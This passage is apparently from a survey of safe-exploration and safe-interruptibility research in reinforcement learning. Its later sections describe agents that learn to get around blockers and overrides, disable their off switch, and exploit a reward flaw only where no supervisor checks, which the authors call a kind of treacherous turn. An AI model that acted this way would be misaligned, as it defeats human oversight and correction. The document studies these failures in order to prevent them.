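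The first environments were five-by-five grids, each with one lava square and one goal. Running out of time after 50 steps was a harmless failure, but stepping on the lava counted as a catastrophe. In the harder version, the agent saw only the squares around it and had to uncover the map as it moved. After training on 1,000 grids, a standard DQN agent still walked into the lava on some new ones.

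Two simple changes significantly reduced catastrophes, even with few training grids. One was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates of each action's value, so that one network's mistake counted for less. The other was a blocker like the one in the Atari experiments, except that it learned from the agent's own simulated deaths instead of from a human. When the blocker rejected an action, the agent moved on to its next choice. With more than 100 training grids, though, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the agent without it, probably because the blocker was too cautious.

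The second test used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin, here with pits of lava in the way. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents and combined their choices, but this made no significant difference to the number of deaths. They suspect this is because the agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and can't change course in mid-air.

They also tried using the five agents to decide when to call a human. Their alarm was based on the score

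U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the average of the agents' estimates of future reward, σ is the standard deviation of those estimates (a measure of how much the agents disagree), and α and β are adjustable weights. After training on ten levels, the disagreement did improve predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. This is discouraging, because a human who hears the alarm one step before the agent lands in the lava can't do anything about it.

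The test environments were also only mildly unfamiliar, since the same generator produced them and the training environments, and the danger was always lava. An agent that fails to avoid familiar lava in a new place is unlikely to do better with a new kind of danger.

### Judging behaviour before the agent tries it

People can often see that an action is dangerous without anyone having to take it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this ability in ReQueST, the method that Rahtz and colleagues later applied in their 3D arena. A world model generates sequences of imagined behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The agent acts in the real environment only after this process ends.

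The user's time is scarce, so it matters which sequences the algorithm generates. ReQueST looks for four kinds:

- sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- sequences with a very high predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the model has mistaken for good
- sequences with a very low predicted reward, which supply examples of danger that ordinary behaviour would rarely produce
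- sequences unlike any that the user has already labelled

For each kind, the algorithm searches for the sequence τ that

maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well the sequence serves its purpose, p is its probability under the world model, and λ controls how realistic it has to be.

In one test of ReQueST, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. Agents that learned only from labels on real behaviour rarely encountered the trap in training and failed 75% of the time in the final test. With ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe state without the agent having visited one, and the agent never entered the trap.

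This result is weaker than it sounds because the users were simulated and always knew the right label. For this task, Reddy and colleagues also wrote the world model by hand and set λ to zero, which let the algorithm query any point on the map, whether or not the agent could reach it in one move. They describe the set-up as a sanity check. A car-racing game was a harder test because the method had to learn its world model from images. It again did better than the alternatives, this time with λ set so high that every imagined sequence had to be feasible. Leaving out the low-reward sequences reduced performance most, since the car on its own rarely left the road in an instructive way.

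The method also needs data for its world model. Reddy and colleagues collected it through random behaviour, which may be unsafe. They argue that the same model can serve many later tasks, so the harm is at least not repeated for each one. They also suggest using safe demonstrations instead, as Rahtz and colleagues later did. Even in the best case, an ordinary RL agent in Rahtz and colleagues' arena fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling.

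Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method relies to some extent on warning signs. An agent near a cliff edge is visibly close to danger, but when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, there is almost no intermediate state between safe and broken that a person could mark as risky. People also have to be able to recognise the danger. Reddy and colleagues doubt that users could meaningfully judge an agent that manages a public transport system or plans a long course of drug treatment.

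Within those limits, this approach can catch a harm that is missing from the cost function, because the user can reject behaviour that nobody thought to list. However, the world model must first generate that behaviour, and a model trained only on kitchens with electric stoves is unlikely to generate a gas leak.

### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent meant to avoid disasters that nobody could describe in advance. As the 2016 paper had noted, hard-coding against every failure is not feasible in a complex environment. The agent starts with a large set of world models, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as it makes observations. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then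 picks the policy whose worst-case expected return across those models is highest.

Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it can also hand a decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It samples one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour according to their current probabilities, and uses them to estimate the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if the mentor's estimated value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

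Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, provided that a program within certain limits on time and memory could detect it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model, and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The bound approaches 1 as β does. It doesn't cover the mentor, who may still cause E.

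The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one except that after E the reward is zero forever. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier observation can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the second model very probably stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks a different plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, calls the mentor.

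In the two-door room, the agent would leave a door closed as long as it still considered a model in which that door was fatal, unless the mentor opened it. Nobody has to describe E or even notice when it happens. Unlike any budget, the theorem therefore covers both harms missing from the cost function and harms the agent has never experienced.

A strong guarantee requires a very pessimistic agent. The constant c is the initial probability of the gloomy model divided by w, so c · w is the initial probability of the gloomy model. If that is one in a million, a guarantee of 99% requires β to be 0.99999999, and the agent has to plan for the worst of almost everything it can't rule out. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control would make the true model much more probable. The gloomy model's probability would rise in proportion, but c would still be small for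 an event that takes a complicated program to detect.

The theorem also applies equally to disasters and welcome novelties, so a very pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause a useful event of this kind either. It can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

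Computation is the larger obstacle, because nobody can carry out the calculation with a set of models rich enough to include the real world. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for others to approximate. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero, but they do not establish how long either takes.

Cohen and Hutter's agent relies only on its mentor's own conduct being safe. The mentor does not have to watch the agent and block its mistakes, as the overseer did in the Atari experiments. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions even if they would never carry it out themselves.

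### Why survival probabilities multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for guarantees that don't require probabilities over world models. In their setting, each step has some probability s of passing without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving T steps is the product

s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T.

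An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

The usual goal in learning theory is for the average loss per step to approach zero, but that is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose the average risk per step over T steps is 1 divided by the square root of T. Over 100 steps, the risk is 10% per step, and the agent survives about 3 times in 100,000. Over 10,000 steps, the risk falls to 1% per step, but the chance of surviving is practically zero. Catastrophe could likewise become almost certain even as the cost rate falls. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's.

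This is impossible, by the two-door argument, unless the agent has a mentor or some other source of knowledge. Even a perfectly safe mentor isn't always enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof places all possible situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts it into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the next. Suppose there are 30,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps but asks the mentor only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in nearly every section. If risk changes as steeply as the proof allows, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 120,000. But the agent takes nearly half a million wrong actions, so its chance of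 surviving is about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

### What an agent can achieve by asking

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy isn't arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class of policies, simple enough for an agent to learn if catastrophes were impossible. They also assume "local generalization", which means that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation x and follows the mentor's advice for situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

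L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't need to know.

Their algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the answer. At other times it draws a policy from the list and checks whether the mentor has ever recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The learning keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. As T grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

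In 2016, Amodei and colleagues doubted whether an agent could tell which of its actions were risky enough to ask about. This algorithm only has to judge unfamiliarity, not risk.

The guarantee improves very slowly, however. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the bound on the extra risk shrinks as

T^(−1/(2n+1)),

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, halving the bound takes eight times as many steps. With ten features, it takes about two million times as many. The corresponding bound on the number of questions, over a million steps with ten features, would allow the agent to ask about 70% of the time. An actual agent might do better than these bounds, but they promise little for one that sees the world through a camera.

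The agent's safety also depends on the mentor, since matching a mentor who will eventually cause a catastrophe does not make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent at all. They contrast their assumptions with those of two earlier papers on constrained MDPs, which guarantee that an agent satisfies constraints it doesn't know at first. In both papers, the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, observes the costs and gets periodic resets, none of which the asking agent has.

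The 2024 paper covered only avoiding catastrophe and left open whether such an agent could also earn a high reward. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, in MDPs with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so reward lost to a disaster counts against the agent even if it acts as well as possible afterward. Two 2019 papers had given guarantees of this sort, but only for finitely many states, where an agent with enough time can ask about every state.

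The algorithm did not have to change. Because it never observes the risks, its guarantee has to hold whatever they are. This requirement keeps its behaviour close enough to the mentor's to earn nearly the same reward.

### Experiments with asking, quitting and abstaining

In practice, an agent has to recognise unfamiliar situations without a perfect measure of similarity. Plaut describes experiments from 2024 and 2026 that tested this in CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall. It had learned to reach the wall, much as the agent in Hubinger's maze learned to look for the green arrow.

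In the 2026 version, an agent that asked for help handed control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules worked best: asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that has been on a level for a long time has probably missed the coin, but Plaut concedes that it depends on running to the wall being harmless. If the wrong goal were fatal, the request would often come too late.

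Another experiment, from 2025, gave language-model agents the option to quit. The researchers tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved software tools, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Telling the agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Detailed instructions about when to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment didn't test a general instruction to be careful, so it doesn't show that the option to quit caused the improvement.

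An agent with no mentor can still abstain if it has a safe fallback with zero reward. Liaw and Plaut proved in 2026 that such an agent can learn when to act, even though a mistake may be arbitrarily bad. It starts with situations close to those it knows from training and gradually moves outwards, avoiding regions where acting has turned out badly. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually with distance from familiar situations, so the agent meets mildly bad outcomes before it reaches terrible ones.

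Local generalization requires a similar kind of gradual change, and Plaut discusses where it might fail. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a similarity measure based on size would mislead the agent, though a better measure would treat the two spots as very different. Plaut would also like agents to learn from close calls, such as a car missing another by inches, but notes that these assumptions cannot easily describe two nearly identical situations, only one of which is irreparable. The two doors are an extreme case because they look identical until one opens.

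## Agents that learn to work around a constraint

An agent that asks a mentor for help gives up control voluntarily, whereas blockers, safety layers and reset policies replace the action its policy chose with another. The agent keeps learning from what happens next, so it can learn about the override as well as the task.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time. When it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, and it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. The shutdowns were not meant to discourage it from going out, but the learning algorithm treats them as part of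 the environment.

This robot only becomes too timid. But if a constraint keeps an agent from a large reward, the same process can lead the agent to get around it, because training reinforces any behaviour that results in fewer interventions and therefore more reward.

### Blind search and planning

An agent can get around a constraint by accident or deliberately. It happens by accident when training tries many variations of behaviour and keeps the ones that earn reward, as when the Road Runner agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed. An agent does it deliberately when its policy contains a model of the constraint and uses that model to predict what the constraint will allow and choose actions accordingly, perhaps without ever having tried them. The experiments of 2016 to 2020 showed only accidental circumvention.

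An agent and a non-agent can produce the same behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a definition that helps to tell them apart. A system counts as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt either if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, the RL training process is an agent, while the policy it produces usually isn't once training has stopped.

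If Saunders and colleagues had stopped training the Road Runner agent and then repaired the Blocker, the agent would presumably have kept running to the same corner, and it could have found another gap only with more training. A policy that planned around the Blocker could have changed its behavior as soon as it had information about the repair.

An agent that searches blindly usually fails many times before it finds a gap, and an overseer can count those failures. It is also unlikely to find a gap that takes several unusual steps in a row if none of those steps earns reward by itself. An agent that plans can combine such steps and may succeed at the first attempt. A clean record during training, such as a low cost rate in Safety Gym, is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a policy that plans.

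### The chosen policy and the executed policy

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which training methods give an agent a reason to avoid overrides. They add one function to the usual MDP,

P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. It has two policies. The chosen policy π, which they call "virtual", is the one the learning algorithm produces. The executed or "empirical" policy is the behaviour an observer would see:

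π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s).

For example, a chosen policy might go left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.3 and over a ledge with probability 0.2. If a constraint rules out the ledge and scales up the other two probabilities in proportion, the executed policy goes left with probability 0.625 and right with probability 0.375.

The function can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the action the agent proposes, so it can describe an overseer who first runs the agent in a simulation or inspects the activity inside its neural network. It also covers unwanted changes, such as those caused by a worn motor or by errors introduced when engineers compress a network to fit a small computer.

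Langlois and Everitt define two incentives that overrides can create. With an adversarial state incentive, training favours policies that lead to states with less oversight, for instance by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch. With an adversarial policy incentive, training favours policies that keep the overseer from stepping in currently. Such a policy might avoid the exact action that triggers a block, or have an internal structure that looks harmless on inspection.

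Neither incentive requires the policy to contain any information about the overseer. An incentive affects the policy if training would produce a different one under a different override rule. This can happen even when the algorithm only receives samples of experience, so even blind search can follow both incentives.

### Which training objectives create the incentives

The standard training objectives all lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, where every action the agent chooses is carried out, but they can lead to different policies when actions may be overridden.

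Direct reward maximisation tries out whole policies and keeps the one with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies, for example, test many slightly different policies and move towards those with the highest totals. These totals include the effect of every override, so the objective favours the policy that does best when overrides occur, which creates both incentives.

Q-learning builds up its policy from estimates of single actions. Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action just carried out towards

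r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Q-learning creates neither incentive, for reasons given below.

Sarsa, a close relative, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action, r + γQ(s′, a′). With overrides, a′ could be either the next action carried out or the next action chosen. Langlois and Everitt call the version that uses the action carried out empirical Sarsa. Its estimate for entering a supervised state reflects the overrides there, so the agent learns to avoid that state. But when the agent picks its current action, it compares the options as if none would be overridden. Empirical Sarsa therefore creates the state incentive but not the policy incentive. It may also fail to settle on any policy, because its equations have no solution for some override rules.

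Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the chosen policy instead and creates neither incentive. Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed the same change under the name Safe Sarsa.

| Training objective | Incentive to seek states with less oversight | Incentive to shape the policy to avoid overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
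| Q-learning | No | No |

In 2017, Leike and colleagues expected that on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the behaviour they are following, would adapt to overrides, and that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning would ignore them. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but still ignores overrides.

### Why Q-learning ignores overrides

The proof has two steps. The first identifies where Q-learning would settle. Once its estimates stop changing on average, they satisfy

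Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where R(s, a) is the expected reward and E is the average over the states that can follow action a. The equation contains rewards, transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not P_A. It is exactly the equation for the same task without an overseer, and it has only one solution. The policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state is therefore the best policy for a world in which nobody intervenes.

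The second step shows that the algorithm's estimates converge to the correct values as long as the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. Overrides affect which actions the agent carries out, and so which estimates it updates, but not the targets of those updates. On average, each target is wrong by at most γ times the largest current error. Since γ is below 1, the errors shrink, and making the updates smaller over time averages out the noise.

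This last condition is a problem for safe exploration. If a Blocker always stops an action, the agent never carries it out, and the action's estimated value never changes. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting some interruptions fail. In one version of their proof, an interruption takes effect with probability up to 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, about one interruption in 14 could still fail after a million steps. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Their guarantee for Q-learning therefore requires that every mistake be reversible and that the agent keep making all of them. Those requirements may be acceptable for a robot that might get wet, but not for a car that might hit somebody.

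The agent also has to update its estimate for the action that was carried out, not the one it proposed. In the warehouse, carrying the robot indoors makes the interruption part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong instead have the interruption replace the robot's actions, so that it walks inside as if it had chosen to. Leike and colleagues had to make a small change to their code for the same reason, so that when an interruption replaced "left" with "up", their agent updated its estimate for "up". Human Intervention RL did the opposite and penalised the agent for the action it had proposed. This made the Blocker part of the task, so even Q-learning would have adapted to it.

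Q-learning also responds to punishment. In another gridworld from Leike and colleagues, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and deducts 30 points if the agent takes a shortcut. Both of their agents, including the one based on Q-learning, learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

### Good behaviour only where somebody checks

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in a toy environment where an agent does a task either in simulation or for real. Either way, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. The real task is worth two points more than the simulated one. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses three points.

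All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same behaviour. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment, which sends the agent to the place it did not choose 10% of the time.

| Algorithm | Where it prefers to act | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | For real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
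| Empirical Sarsa | In simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | For real | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that always completed the task would average 1.8. An agent trained with evolution strategies beat this average by behaving well only in the simulation, where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until the stakes are high enough for it to gain by stopping.

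A policy can behave in a way that looks like deliberate deception without planning. This one was a small table of numbers with no model of a supervisor. The algorithm found it by blind search and needed orders of magnitude more experience than the others to do so.

Langlois and Everitt write that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices here, despite their low rewards, because they exploit the flaw openly, which shows the overseer that the reward is wrong. This is an advantage if somebody then corrects the reward, but until then the agent never completes the real task.

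### The whisky problem

In Leike and colleagues' whisky gridworld, an agent walks towards a gold coin worth 50 points and can drink a flask of whisky on the way for 5 more. If it drinks, 90% of its later moves are random, so it takes far longer to reach the gold. The agent does better by walking around the flask.

The Q-learning agent drinks the whisky. It values each state as if it could still walk straight to the gold, ignoring the random moves that follow drinking just as it would ignore an overseer's interventions. Under that assumption, the whisky adds 5 points and has no drawback.

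Langlois and Everitt ran the four algorithms on a smaller version of this gridworld, and on another where an interruption may permanently stop the agent unless it first takes a detour to disable its off switch.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

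None of them got both right. The result for virtual Sarsa and the off switch is the least certain, because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies.

Mathematically, an overseer's correction is the same as an injury that makes the agent stagger, because both change the policy the agent executes without changing the one it chose. A robot that ignores overrides would therefore also fail to learn to protect its motors, because it would judge every plan as if the motors still worked.

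Designers can sometimes get around this by treating damage as part of the environment. If the algorithm records the move the drunken agent chose, instead of the random one it made, Q-learning will learn that moves after drinking the whisky tend to go wrong, and will avoid the whisky. It can still ignore an overseer if the algorithm records overrides in the usual way. But this approach works only for disturbances that depend on what the policy proposes in the current state, which excludes the supervisor who runs simulations. The designers also have to know beforehand which disturbances are damage and which are oversight, and writing a complete cost function requires the same kind of foresight.

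### From small tables to large neural networks

The convergence proofs apply to algorithms that store a separate number for every action in every state. A neural network can't do this for camera images or pages of text. It uses the same parameters for all situations, so learning about one changes its estimates for others, and the proofs no longer hold.

Leike and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that the pattern holds in small networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the button that disabled interruptions, while A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press it. But Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several steps before it applies the maximum, and the researchers had switched this feature off. With three-step sums, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those sums include the results of actions that the agent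 actually carried out, so this common way to speed up learning presumably makes Rainbow sensitive to overrides too.

The larger gap is that Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether policy-search methods could easily be made safe to interrupt. These methods include policy gradients, such as PPO and TRPO, which adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Developers commonly use policy gradients to train language models.

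Langlois and Everitt tested one policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, on a single choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1. The override favoured whichever options the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best option and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to put most of their weight on the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost equally between the best two and averaged −0.54. It responded to the override but did not benefit from doing so, and Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work. Policy-gradient algorithms are behind most large systems, but the evidence on them consists of this odd result from a toy problem and A2C's behaviour with the button. The A2C result is more worrying because it is exactly what a state incentive would produce.

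*Discovering Agents*, which Everitt also co-wrote, cautions that an analysis can miss an incentive if it treats one part of a system as the only agent. Many policy-gradient systems, including A2C, have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their value. On its own, the critic seems to aim only for accurate predictions, so an analysis that treats it as the only agent finds no incentive to influence the world, even though the actor and critic together clearly have one.

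The other caution concerns the causal diagrams that Langlois and Everitt use to define incentives. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues show that a similar diagram of a recommender system supports opposite conclusions, depending on how the system's designers built their model of the user. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if nothing in them adapts except the agent's decisions. A Blocker that people retrain after each failure would break this condition. The objection doesn't apply to the proof for Q-learning, which rests on the equation rather than a diagram.

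A further difficulty arises when several agents learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which agents that learn from their joint actions remain safe to interrupt. These conditions are not enough for agents that learn independently, which also need to detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

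All these results concern what training does to a policy. A large language model can also adapt during a task, with its parameters fixed. If it reads about a restriction, it may change its plan at once, so it can meet the definition in *Discovering Agents* without further training. In 2026 some AI agents went beyond the boundaries of their tests, and the UK AI Security Institute examined one such case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

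An agent can plan without resisting interruption. Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an ideal planner, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safe to interrupt in the weak sense that the harm interruptions do to its decisions tends to zero when averaged over time. It keeps planning as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong could write that assumption into the planner, but the designers of a large neural network cannot do the same because they do not write its plans.
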